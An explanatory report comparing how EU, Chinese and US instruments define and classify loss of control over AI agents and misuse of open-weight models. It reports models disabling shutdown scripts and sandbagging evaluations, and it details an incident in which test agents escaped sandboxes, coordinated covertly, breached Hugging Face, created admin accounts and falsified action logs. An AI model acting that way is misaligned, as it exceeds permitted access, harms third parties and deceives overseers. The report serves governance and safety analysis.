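# Loss of control over AI agents and misuse of open-weight models: how regulators and developers define, classify and monitor the two risks

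## What the two risk categories are and who uses them

AI regulators and developers now list loss of control and misuse of open-weight models separately from ordinary product faults such as wrong answers or leaked data. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. Misuse of an open-weight model means that someone downloads the trained parameters a developer has published and adapts the model for a use that a statute, the model's licence or the criminal law forbids. Official documents in Europe, China and three US states deal with one or both risks, but they differ in wording and legal force, so an event can count under one document and not under another.

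### Reasoning models, agents and open weights

A reasoning model is a language model that its developer has trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers or acts. These steps help with long problems in mathematics, programming and planning. A model that plans well may also find ways around the pre-release tests that most safety rules rely on. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the newest guidance from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, cites industry reports of models that detected an evaluation and then, to get a more favourable result, lowered their performance or disguised what they had already done.

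An agent is a model connected to tools (a browser, a command line, a payment account) that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human input between them. A person can catch a chatbot's mistake before acting on it, but an agent has already acted on its mistake and may take several more actions before anyone looks. Regulators therefore had to decide where human checks belong and what an agent may do between them. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes one answer, a Chinese policy of May 2026 under which developers should tell users about an agent's autonomous decisions and users should keep the final say.

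Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. Chinese and European documents mostly call these models "open-source". A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse, close an account, tighten a filter or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it has none of these controls over copies that others have downloaded. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* counted thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" variants, which people have modified to remove the safeguards, on Hugging Face, the main public repository. Hundreds of them derive from gpt-oss, an open-weight model whose release OpenAI had delayed for extra safety testing.

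The risk from misuse of open-weight models depends on how capable the models are. The second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put them less than a year behind the leading closed models. If that gap holds, capabilities that leading companies now offer with safeguards will be available within about a year in open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove.

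Open-weight models also have defensive uses. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reported that Hugging Face analysed an intrusion into its own systems in July 2026 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, because more tightly restricted US models had proved less useful for the forensic work. The same access that lets security teams inspect and modify such a model for defence also lets criminals modify it.

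### Where the two categories part and where they meet

The two risks differ in whose intention the outcome serves. In a loss of control, the system departs from what its operators want. Framework 3.0 includes such a case, in which an agent with a legitimate task breaks the rules and carries out a cyberattack that nobody ordered. In misuse, the model does what a person wants, and that person is breaking a rule, as when a criminal retrains a downloaded model to write malware.

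Loss of control and misuse may cause damage that looks identical. An investigator who finds a breached hospital network cannot tell from the breach alone which one occurred, and needs to know what instructions and permissions the AI system had and who gave them.

In both risks, the original developer can no longer correct the outcome, whereas it can correct an ordinary fault by issuing a fix. A fix for an open-weight model reaches only the people who choose to install it, and someone who has removed the safeguards on purpose will not. In a loss of control, the means of correction have failed. Framework 3.0 cites reports of models that received a shutdown instruction, altered or disabled the shutdown script and continued the task. Operators may regain control of a runaway system later, so the loss is a matter of degree, and definitions differ on how long or how complete the failure has to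 be.

One model can fall into both categories. In August 2026 Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the barriers of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. The institute was running that copy and could stop it. If a copy on an unknown user's server did the same with its safeguards removed, neither Moonshot nor any regulator could switch it off directly.

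Searching these texts for the phrase "loss of control" is also unreliable, because drafters have used it for other things. The 2025 edition of the Chinese framework has an entry on "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. That entry is about misuse, since it concerns terrorists who learn from a model how to build such weapons. The 2024 edition also uses the phrase for a self-driving or diagnostic system that fails after improper use or an outside attack.

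### The instruments and their legal force

The EU AI Act is binding law, and its rules for general-purpose AI models (models that can do many distinct tasks and be built into many products) have applied since August 2025. The most capable of these models carry what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning risk on a large scale. Their providers must also evaluate the models, assess and mitigate the risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

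The Act is vague on how to do this, and the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 fills in the detail. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the incentive to sign the Code is a presumption of conformity, which means regulators will assume that a provider who follows the Code complies with the Act. A provider may refuse to sign, as Meta announced it would, but must then show compliance in some other way.

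Signatories must always assess four risks, one of which is loss of control. The list covers misuse of open-weight models only under two of the other risks, cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, so a European assessor will find it classified by type of harm rather than by how the developer released the model.

Some duties differ for open models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Code's documentation commitments do not apply to free and open-source models unless they carry systemic risk. Signatories must protect a model from theft only until they release it publicly or retire it. From 2 August 2026, the European Commission can enforce the rules by demanding information, access to models and recalls. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A recall can take an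 open-weight model off the market but cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded.

In the United States, the relevant law is state law. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier-AI statutes that, once each takes effect, require covered developers to report what the statutes call "critical safety incidents". Thresholds of computing power and revenue determine which developers are covered. The statutes' political future is less certain, because a federal executive order of December 2025 targets state laws that obstruct federal AI policy.

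Developers write their own safety frameworks, which are published policies that link levels of dangerous capability or behaviour to required safeguards. A framework starts as a promise that the company can rewrite. Google DeepMind has one of the older frameworks, and *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced its third version, which covers a wider range of risks.

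The Code sets firmer requirements for its signatories. They must have a framework, justify in it the criteria by which they accept a risk, review it at least once a year and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. Each company still chooses the level of risk it will accept. CSET saw some protection in the requirement to fix that level in advance, because a provider then cannot relax it just before a launch. An auditor can therefore hold a company to the level it chose, but has much less basis for judging whether that level is appropriate.

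### How China's framework came to name both risks

China has no general AI law. It adds AI provisions to existing laws, as the newsletter AI Safety in China describes, and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. The AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding guide, belongs to the preparatory stage of that work. It has had three editions, each released in September during the country's cybersecurity week.

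The second, Framework 2.0 of September 2025, was written by institutes and companies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI. The national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT/CC, organised their work, according to the official announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Release Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The framework appeared as a technical document of TC260, the standards committee. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, noted that the acknowledgements name Alibaba, Huawei and leading research laboratories and universities. They took this breadth as a sign that the text may serve as a foundation for later policy.

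TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) already lists loss of control, as the last of its ethical risks. It describes a possible future in which AI acquires outside resources, replicates itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control from humans. That version's list of risks does not mention open weights. The closest entry is about reuse, where a security flaw in a foundation model passes to every model built on it.

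The preface of Framework 2.0 gives two reasons for the revision, according to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025): the arrival of high-performance reasoning models and the open-sourcing of small, efficient models, which made AI much easier to deploy. The drafters added a governance principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, and an appendix that begins with human control at critical stages. They also proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

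Framework 2.0 also added a third class of risk, for wider effects on society, to version 1.0's two classes, which were risks inherent in the technology and risks from its application. Geopolitechs counts three classes in version 1.0, but the text has two. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from SESEC, the European standardisation expert in China, lists two further changes: five risk levels based on a system's application, level of intelligence and scale of use, and guidelines that cover a system's life cycle.

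Sheehan and Singer called Framework 2.0 "the first authoritative discussion" by the Chinese government of the risks of open-weight models. A comparison with version 1.0 largely supports this, although version 1.0 had already raised the concern about flaws spreading downstream a year earlier. Framework 2.0 linked that concern to open-source release and warned that open foundation models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Sheehan and Singer found its remedy unsatisfying. It called only for stronger assessment of how flaws spread, which does not address criminal misuse.

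Framework 3.0 replaced this edition on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice of its release, the CAC again guided the work and TC260 organised it. The new text is more exact about open models: others may remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and the developer cannot update or repair every copy. The same entry also lists defects of closed models, including opaque rules and safeguards that outsiders can hardly audit, so it is not an argument for closing models.

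The Chinese framework's treatment of loss of control has changed more. It still includes escape from human control among the wider effects on society, but it now also lists unauthorised acquisition of permissions, deception of testers and refusal of instructions as present defects of models, and it has an appendix on managing the risks of agents. Anyone who cites the framework on loss of control therefore has to give the edition and the clause.

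None of this directly binds developers. Sheehan and Singer cautioned that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and they did not expect that to change. Loss of control is one of nearly thirty risks in Framework 2.0, and how the Party ranks them is unclear from the text. According to a summary in AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term.

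Sheehan and Singer thought the framework was mainly domestic, and what followed each edition supports them, though its official English translation leaves open the possibility that it is diplomacy written for foreign readers. TC260 had a draft plan of standards ready four months after version 1.0, and ten days after Framework 2.0 it invited organisations to help write a standard on grading risks. The policy of May 2026 names "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents, and The Standard reported in September that China had begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety. If that standard takes effect, the caveat about content control will need revising for agents. There is no comparable sign yet for open-weight models.

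### The order of work

The best place to start when applying these instruments to a model or event is the definition, because it determines whether there is anything to classify. Classification comes next and determines which law covers the model and who must comply, which may be a company that modified the model rather than the one that trained it. Testing belongs before release, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot reverse the release afterwards. Monitoring then has to catch whatever the tests missed. Reporting comes last and leaves the least time. Under the Code, a provider may have two days to report an incident that affects critical infrastructure, which is too short to start working out what the terms mean.

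## Deciding whether an event counts as loss of control

Assessors can agree on the facts of an event and still disagree about whether it was a loss of control, because the main definitions set different conditions. Under the EU's Code of Practice, it may be enough that people could not reliably direct a model. The *International AI Safety Report* also requires that control be very hard to regain, and the clauses on control in California's statute require death, injury or the prospect of enormous damage. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a good case for comparing these definitions, because OpenAI and outside investigators have published long reports about it.

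### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit security flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computers that should have kept them off the open internet. The company had turned off some safeguards to see everything the models could do. Agents running on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration and never meant to release, were mostly responsible for the breach. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

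Many of the agents had impossible tasks, though nobody had intended this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The agents were not supposed to be able to communicate, but they had found a way to leave messages in an internal service that supplied software packages, and they used it mostly to share ways of cheating.

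The independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the attackers ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

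METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, whereas early reports, such as Fortune (2026), described them as looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Most agents already had the expected answer but expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and probably unauthorised, but went ahead anyway.

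Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the signs of trouble OpenAI had in the weeks before the breach. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After an outage on 4 July the security team took the package service offline and rebuilt it, which also erased the message board. The managers in charge of the response did not know how important the board was. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board a day later.

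The attack on Hugging Face was over before OpenAI knew about it. Many of the agents' runs ended around the start of 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off access the next day. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI was alerted on 19 July, when agents were breaking into its internal network. On 20 July, staff found the link to Hugging Face, notified the company, stopped the running ExploitGym tests and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, but it found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

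There is independent evidence of what the agents did and why, but the account of how OpenAI detected and contained them comes only from OpenAI. METR analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, relying heavily on AI systems because there were too many to read by hand. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and the extent of the security damage from its review.

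### The conditions in the official texts

The Code of Practice has the broadest definition among the instruments with legal weight. Its text, available in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, describes risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Losing any one of these abilities is enough, and because of the word "reliably", an ability can count as lost even if it still works some of the time. The Code lists possible causes: misalignment with human intent or values, self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to changes of goal, power-seeking, and the autonomous creation or improvement of other AI. The risks "may emerge" from these, so an assessor does not have to prove any of them.

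OpenAI clearly could not reliably direct its agents while they were attacking another company instead of doing their tasks. It is harder to say whether it had lost the ability to shut them down. When staff ordered the tests stopped on 20 July, the order took effect. On 27 June they could have stopped an earlier run but chose not to. During the attack nobody tried, because nobody with the authority to end the test knew what was happening. The Code's wording does not settle whether people have lost the ability to shut down an agent when they could do so but do not know they need to.

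The main objection to the Code's definition is that it covers too much. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, which studies risks from advanced AI, point out that, read literally, the definition includes faults that already happen. They mention a coding agent that deleted a company's database despite an instruction to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator, which bought a product when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest one. They think the drafters must have meant something more serious, because the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale.

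The Code's rules of interpretation favour this narrower reading. Under one of its recitals, signatories resolve doubts about the listed risks by looking at the probability and severity of harm and at the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. On that reading, a breach of one company is a doubtful case if the company contained it within days, as happened here. But the Code defines loss of control as a risk rather than an event, so a provider has to assess what its model could do. An event that caused limited damage can be strong evidence that the same behaviour could cause much more. An assessor can therefore leave open whether the breach was a loss of control in the Code's sense and still conclude that the research model carried the risk. Whether the Code's duties cover a model its developer never meant to release is a separate classification question.

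The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* used a much stricter definition, under which AI systems must "come to operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The report called such scenarios hypothetical. AI systems would need capabilities for undermining control well beyond those of the systems of the time. They would also have to use those capabilities, either because someone designed them to or because a technical fault caused unintended behaviour.

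The 2026 edition no longer refers to the lack of a path to regaining control. As quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), it requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The same event can therefore meet one definition but not the other. If engineers knew how to stop a system but had to shut down a national power grid to do it, the event would meet the 2026 definition but probably not the 2025 one. If they could see no way to stop it for a week and then found one that wasn't costly, the 2025 definition would fit better, at least during that week.

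The breach probably meets neither condition. OpenAI had an obvious way to regain control, which was to stop the runs and lock away the model, and it did so within days of noticing. This was expensive, since the company rebuilt a compromised computing cluster, stopped all training and use of the research model, and delayed other training runs. Neither OpenAI nor METR gave a figure for the cost, and the definition doesn't set a threshold for "extremely costly", but the phrase seems unlikely to cover a setback that one company absorbed.

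*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* supports the narrow wording because catastrophic events need a different kind of emergency response from lesser ones. But responders often cannot apply it until the emergency is over. On 11 July nobody could have said whether there was a clear path to regaining control, because the one company that could stop the agents did not know they had escaped. Stix and colleagues similarly note that in slow cases it may be impossible to identify the moment when people lost control. A definition that depends on the outcome works for research and later inquiries, but much less well for deciding whether to raise an alarm.

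China's framework describes a scenario instead of setting conditions. The agents did acquire outside resources, as the AI does in the 2024 edition. But the reports describe no attempt to take control from humans as an end in itself, and no test exists for the self-awareness that the scenario also includes. Self-awareness is the weakest part of the description, because a developer could always deny it. Framework 2.0 lists escape from human control among the risks to society as a whole, a scale that the breach did not reach. Framework 3.0 avoids the problem of establishing self-awareness by also listing observable behaviour. Its list of model defects includes a cyberattack that nobody ordered, which closely matches the breach, so the event could count as a model defect under this edition even if it did not count as loss of control under the previous one.

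California's SB 53 refers to control in its definition of catastrophic risk and in its list of critical safety incidents. The definition, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), includes a frontier model that evades "the control of its frontier developer or user". It applies only to a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the list of critical safety incidents includes loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. At least one person must be killed or injured for the loss of control to count under that item.

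The agents evaded OpenAI's control in any ordinary sense, but neither report describes a death, an injury or damage near $1 billion, so the breach does not meet the harm conditions of either provision. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, also lists a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer's controls or monitoring, which is relevant to whether OpenAI had to report the breach.

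A court can check whether a harm threshold has been met, and the threshold keeps regulators from receiving too many trivial reports. But it also makes the classification depend on luck. If the agents had believed that a hospital's computers held clues about the scorer, the same behaviour might have injured patients and met the statute's test. A developer that wants to learn from such events needs to record them even when no one is hurt, whatever the statute requires.

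The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that Stix and colleagues quote, is at the other extreme. It lists seven kinds of behaviour, any of which would count as loss of control, including acting contrary to instructions, operating beyond the intended scope and subverting oversight or shutdown mechanisms. The breach meets several of these criteria, but much ordinary faulty software would also qualify, since a program with a bug behaves contrary to its designers' instructions. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public sources, similarly notes that if the term is used loosely, a chatbot that gets around a guardrail is technically a case of it.

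| Text | Harm | Difficulty of regaining control | Cause or behaviour | Does the breach count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Not mentioned; large-scale on the narrower reading | Not a condition | Listed causes are examples | Yes on the wording, doubtful on the narrower reading |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | Not a condition | No clear path | Design or technical fault | No |
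| The same report, 2026 | Not a condition | Extremely costly or impossible | Open | Probably not |
| Chinese framework, 2024 description | Not a condition | Not a condition | AI competes with humans for control | No |
| SB 53, evasion clause | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Not a condition | Model evades developer or user | Behaviour fits, harm does not |
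| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Only for its catch-all item | Not a condition | Any of seven behaviours | Yes |

### Intent, deception and the number of systems

None of these texts requires malice. OpenAI said early on, in a statement Fortune repeated, that the models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the test. This does not rule out classifying the breach as a loss of control, but it does help separate loss of control from misuse, since no person ordered the attack and the agents were not serving anyone's criminal plan.

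Deception is harder to judge because the evidence is mixed. METR found that at least a fifth of the agents in its data showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained falsified entries that showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the falsifications METR noticed were small tests, though it could not rule out having missed better ones. In the cases it saw, the agents' reasoning was about fooling the automatic scorer rather than people.

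The Code's glossary defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including behaviour that evades oversight. A falsified record misleads a human reader as much as it misleads a scoring program, so the agents' purpose matters less than it first seems. It is debatable whether small tests in about a hundred transcripts count as systematic. An assessor can apply the Code's definition of loss of control without settling this, because deception is only one possible cause under that definition, but the answer affects how far anyone can trust the logs.

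The texts also differ on whether loss of control involves one system or several. The Code refers to "a model" and SB 53 to "a frontier model", while the *International AI Safety Report* covers "one or more" systems. In the breach, each agent did only a small part of the work. One found credentials their owners had left exposed online, another found a way into the servers, and others passed on instructions. METR judged that the group achieved results that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. An assessor who examined each agent separately would find hundreds of minor violations and might miss the attack.

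After an agent was stopped, other agents could still use what it had left behind. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents running on a different internal model found security keys and code left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access. When agents share tools or messages, the classification should cover the whole group and whatever it has stored. OpenAI had regained control only once it had dealt with both.

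### Grading an event by severity and persistence

If the definitions disagree because each sets a single threshold at a different point, an obvious remedy is to use several thresholds. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works on the future of AI and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost of the outcome. They placed these 12 on axes of severity (how many people are affected and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop both the AI system and the harmful process it has started).

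For both axes they used the same measure, the estimated cost in dollars, on a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

A cost of $1 scores 0, and a cost of $550 trillion, which represents human extinction, scores 100. Each tenfold increase in cost adds about 7 points. The least costly of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores about 71.

Stix and colleagues derived three degrees from this. Deviation covers events that cost less than $1.4 billion (62 points) and are easy to contain. Bounded loss of control covers events above that threshold that people can contain with difficulty, perhaps at great cost, and includes 8 of the 12 scenarios. Strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity. It covers the other 4 scenarios, all of which involve human extinction. The $1.4 billion threshold comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated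 a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion; Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. They do not regard a Deviation as loss of control, and they infer from the literature that nothing that had happened by 2025 counts as loss of control.

This inference is weak. The 12 scenarios come from works about future AI, and the authors kept a scenario only if they could estimate the cost of its outcome. Writers on the future of AI have little reason to describe a small incident in enough detail for such an estimate, so the absence of small events from the graph reflects what those writers worried about more than what loss of control is.

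The single measure of cost is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to classify a real event. Every scenario has the same score for severity and persistence, so the two axes amount to one. Stix and colleagues concede that the two need not always match, but consider them close enough for their 12 scenarios. In the breach, they differed. Nothing in the published reports suggests losses of $1.4 billion, so the breach is a Deviation by cost. But a Deviation should also be simple to stop at little or no cost, and this event lasted days across two companies, resumed after a rebuild that should have ended it, and forced OpenAI to retire a family of research models. By persistence alone, it looks more like a bounded loss of control.

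The taxonomy has no category for this kind of case, but Stix and colleagues write that some contained events may be early signs of worse ones. OpenAI itself called the breach a "warning shot", and so did one of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. When using the taxonomy, it is sensible to record severity and persistence separately, in words if no figures exist, so that a low cost does not hide a slow recovery. Other scales also avoid a single cut-off. *Signals in the Noise* cites one from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, with warning levels from 0 to 5.

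### Looking for the point where control failed

Safety engineers in other industries start from the controls rather than the damage. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), a method they describe as well established in safety-critical industries. STAMP treats people, machines and organisations as a control structure in which a controller gives commands through actuators, a process responds, and sensors report back. The process has to stay within limits called safety constraints, and a system that leaves those limits is by definition out of control.

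STPA is the analysis method that goes with this model. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then maps the control structure, identifies commands that would be unsafe to give or to leave out, and works out how each of these control errors could happen. A fault in the AI model is only one possible cause. Barrett and colleagues stress that a system can become dangerous even when every AI component works exactly as its developers trained it to.

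Under this method, control had failed by 26 May, more than six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July. Many of OpenAI's agents were not supposed to communicate with agents in other runs or reach the open internet, and agents had broken both constraints by that date.

The method also shows which parts of the control process failed. The sensors worked at least partly, since OpenAI had a sighting in May and an alert in June. The controller's understanding of the process failed, because the people who handled the July outage treated it as a security problem in one service and did not realise that agents were organising through it. The decision on 27 June to let the run continue counts as a missing command. The actuator, here the ability to stop the tests, worked when someone finally used it. Barrett and colleagues also report a distinction between active loss of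 control, in which an AI system undermines oversight, and passive loss, in which people stop exercising it, and the breach involved some of each.

This method is more useful for preventing the next event than any of the legal definitions, but it makes a poor legal test because whoever writes the constraints decides what counts as loss of control. A careless developer with few limits would record far fewer losses of control than a cautious one with strict limits. The method also does not distinguish an AI system that works around its overseers from a valve that sticks, because both take a process outside its limits. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed a simple control structure and have not yet fully dealt with systems of several AI agents. They also acknowledge that their framework does not address alignment. It therefore cannot explain why the agents tried to get out.

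### Whose control, and over what

All of these approaches assume that everyone knows what control is. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that the literature has never established what control is, which leaves it unclear what people lose. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Goals that are certain to be achieved do not count.

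On this account, being in control requires four things. People must be able to set and change goals. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which engineers call requisite variety. And the goals of the parts must be sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole. People can lose control if any of these fails.

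People can lose control without an AI system gaining it, because disruption alone can stop them from achieving their goals. Whether control has been lost also always depends on whose control is meant and at what level. One group may lose control while another keeps it, and a person may lose control of a detail but keep control of the larger aim.

The breach supports both points. Hugging Face never controlled OpenAI's agents, so it did not lose control under a definition based on control of the AI. It did temporarily lose control of its own servers. OpenAI lost control of what the test runs were doing but could still decide whether the research model would continue to exist. The agents gained little of what they sought. By 13 July, as far as METR could tell, they had found no general way to fool the scorer, and they sometimes interfered with one another. A definition that requires an AI to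 take over would exclude most of these events.

The drawback of this definition is its breadth. Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in their sense is possible with AI far below superintelligence and has long been possible. An outage at a cloud provider would qualify if it kept a shop from serving its customers. No regulator could attach a reporting duty to a concept this broad. It works better as a preliminary step, because an assessor who first names the person and the goal is less likely to argue about the wrong loss.

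### Questions for an assessor

Where a statute or code applies, its wording decides the classification, and the other approaches help to establish the facts it needs. An assessor can put these questions to any event:

1. Which text applies, in which edition, and does it define an event or a risk?
2. Who was supposed to control the system, and what limits had they set for it?
3. Did a person order the outcome? If so, the event is probably misuse.
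4. Which ability failed: directing the system, modifying it or shutting it down? Did anyone try, or did nobody know that there was something to stop?
5. When did the system first cross a limit, and when did someone with the authority to act find out?
6. Did one system act or several, and would stopping any one of them have ended the event?
7. What did it take to regain control, and did credentials, accounts, messages or copies of the model survive the shutdown?
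8. What harm followed, and what harm could the same behaviour have caused against a different target?
9. Did the system falsify records or mislead its monitors, and what evidence exists apart from logs that it could have altered?

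## Deciding whether an open-weight model is being put to a prohibited use

An assessor who calls a use of an open-weight model "prohibited" has to name the rule that forbids it. The rule may be in a statute, such as Article 5 of the EU AI Act, in the model's licence or usage policy, or in criminal or weapons law. Different people can enforce each, and a use that breaks one rule may be allowed under another.

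Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans a short list of AI practices. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. National market surveillance authorities impose these fines, and the EU's AI Office does so for some systems. A model's licence is a private agreement, so normally only the developer who granted it can sue over a breach. Police and prosecutors enforce the criminal law against individuals, whatever tool the offender used. A prosecutor who charges someone with fraud or making a chemical weapon does not have to show that the AI Act or the licence also forbade it.

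One act can break all of these rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, leaves prosecutors free to bring charges over conduct that Article 5 also bans. Where the AI Act penalty is itself criminal in nature, member states must make sure nobody is punished twice for the same conduct.

### Applying Article 5 step by step

The first step is to match the use to a practice on the list. Malware, fraud and biological weapons are not on it, so many of the misuses people fear most from open-weight models fall under criminal law and the separate duties on models with systemic risk. The second step is to check which acts the ban covers, because the wording varies between bans. Covington's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a law firm's summary, points out that the ban on predicting crimes, for instance, covers putting a system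 into service only when this is done "for this specific purpose".

| Banned practice | Acts the ban covers |
|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation or deception; harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities; social scoring | Placing on the market, putting into service, use |
| Predicting crime from profiling alone; building face databases by untargeted scraping; inferring emotions at work or in education; deducing traits such as race or political opinions from biometric data | Placing on the market, putting into service for that specific purpose, use |
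| Real-time remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement | Use only, with exceptions |
| Intimate imagery without consent; child sexual abuse material | Placing on the market, putting into service, use, each under extra conditions |

A company places a system on the market when it first makes it available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it does not matter whether users pay, or whether they download the system or use it through a cloud service. A free download can therefore count, although a hobbyist who uploads a file with no commercial purpose could argue that it doesn't. Putting a system into service means supplying it to a deployer for first use, or supplying it for the company's own use. Use covers everything after that, including misuse.

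The third step, and the hardest for open weights, is to ask whether the thing in question is an AI system. Article 5 applies to systems. A file of weights is a model, which becomes part of a system once someone adds the software that lets people use it. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the European Commission's guidelines on Article 5 likewise discuss general-purpose systems rather than models. A developer who publishes weights with working code and a demonstration page has probably published a system. One who publishes only the weights can argue that whoever builds the application is responsible for it.

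This argument is weaker than it looks for the newest bans. The legislators mentioned open-source releases when they explained what providers of AI systems must do, so they evidently expected some of these releases to be covered. But they did not say how much must accompany the weights for a release to be covered, and without a court ruling an assessor should record this as unresolved.

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, as well as systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also exempts individuals who use a system in a purely personal, non-professional way, but not the company that supplied it. The Future of Privacy Forum found the Commission's treatment of research inconsistent, because the guidelines count in-house development as "putting into service", while the Act exempts development before that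 stage. A laboratory that alters a downloaded model without releasing it therefore cannot be certain whether the exemption applies.

An assessor should look beyond the provider's intentions. The law firm summary *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, by Paul, Weiss, explains that some of the bans apply regardless of what the provider or deployer intended or knew, as long as the system has or may have the prohibited effect. This matters for open-weight models because their publishers often say that they did not intend a particular use.

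### Why an open-source licence is no defence

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless they are placed on the market or put into service as high-risk systems, or fall under Article 5 (prohibited practices) or Article 50 (transparency). Paul, Weiss also reads the open-source exclusion as unable to exempt a practice that Article 5 bans, although most of the Act's general exclusions can.

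Legislators created the exemption to spare people who share software from paperwork that would discourage sharing. The exception for Article 5 fits that purpose because Article 5 bans practices rather than requiring paperwork. A social scoring system also does the same harm to the people it scores whether its code is public or secret.

The open-source exemption is unlikely to protect a company that downloads a harmless open-source system and uses it for a banned practice. The company might claim protection because the exceptions to the exemption refer to placing on the market and putting into service but not to use. However, putting into service includes supply for one's own use, and the 2026 regulation explicitly treats deployers' abuse of lawful systems as banned use, with no exception for open-source systems.

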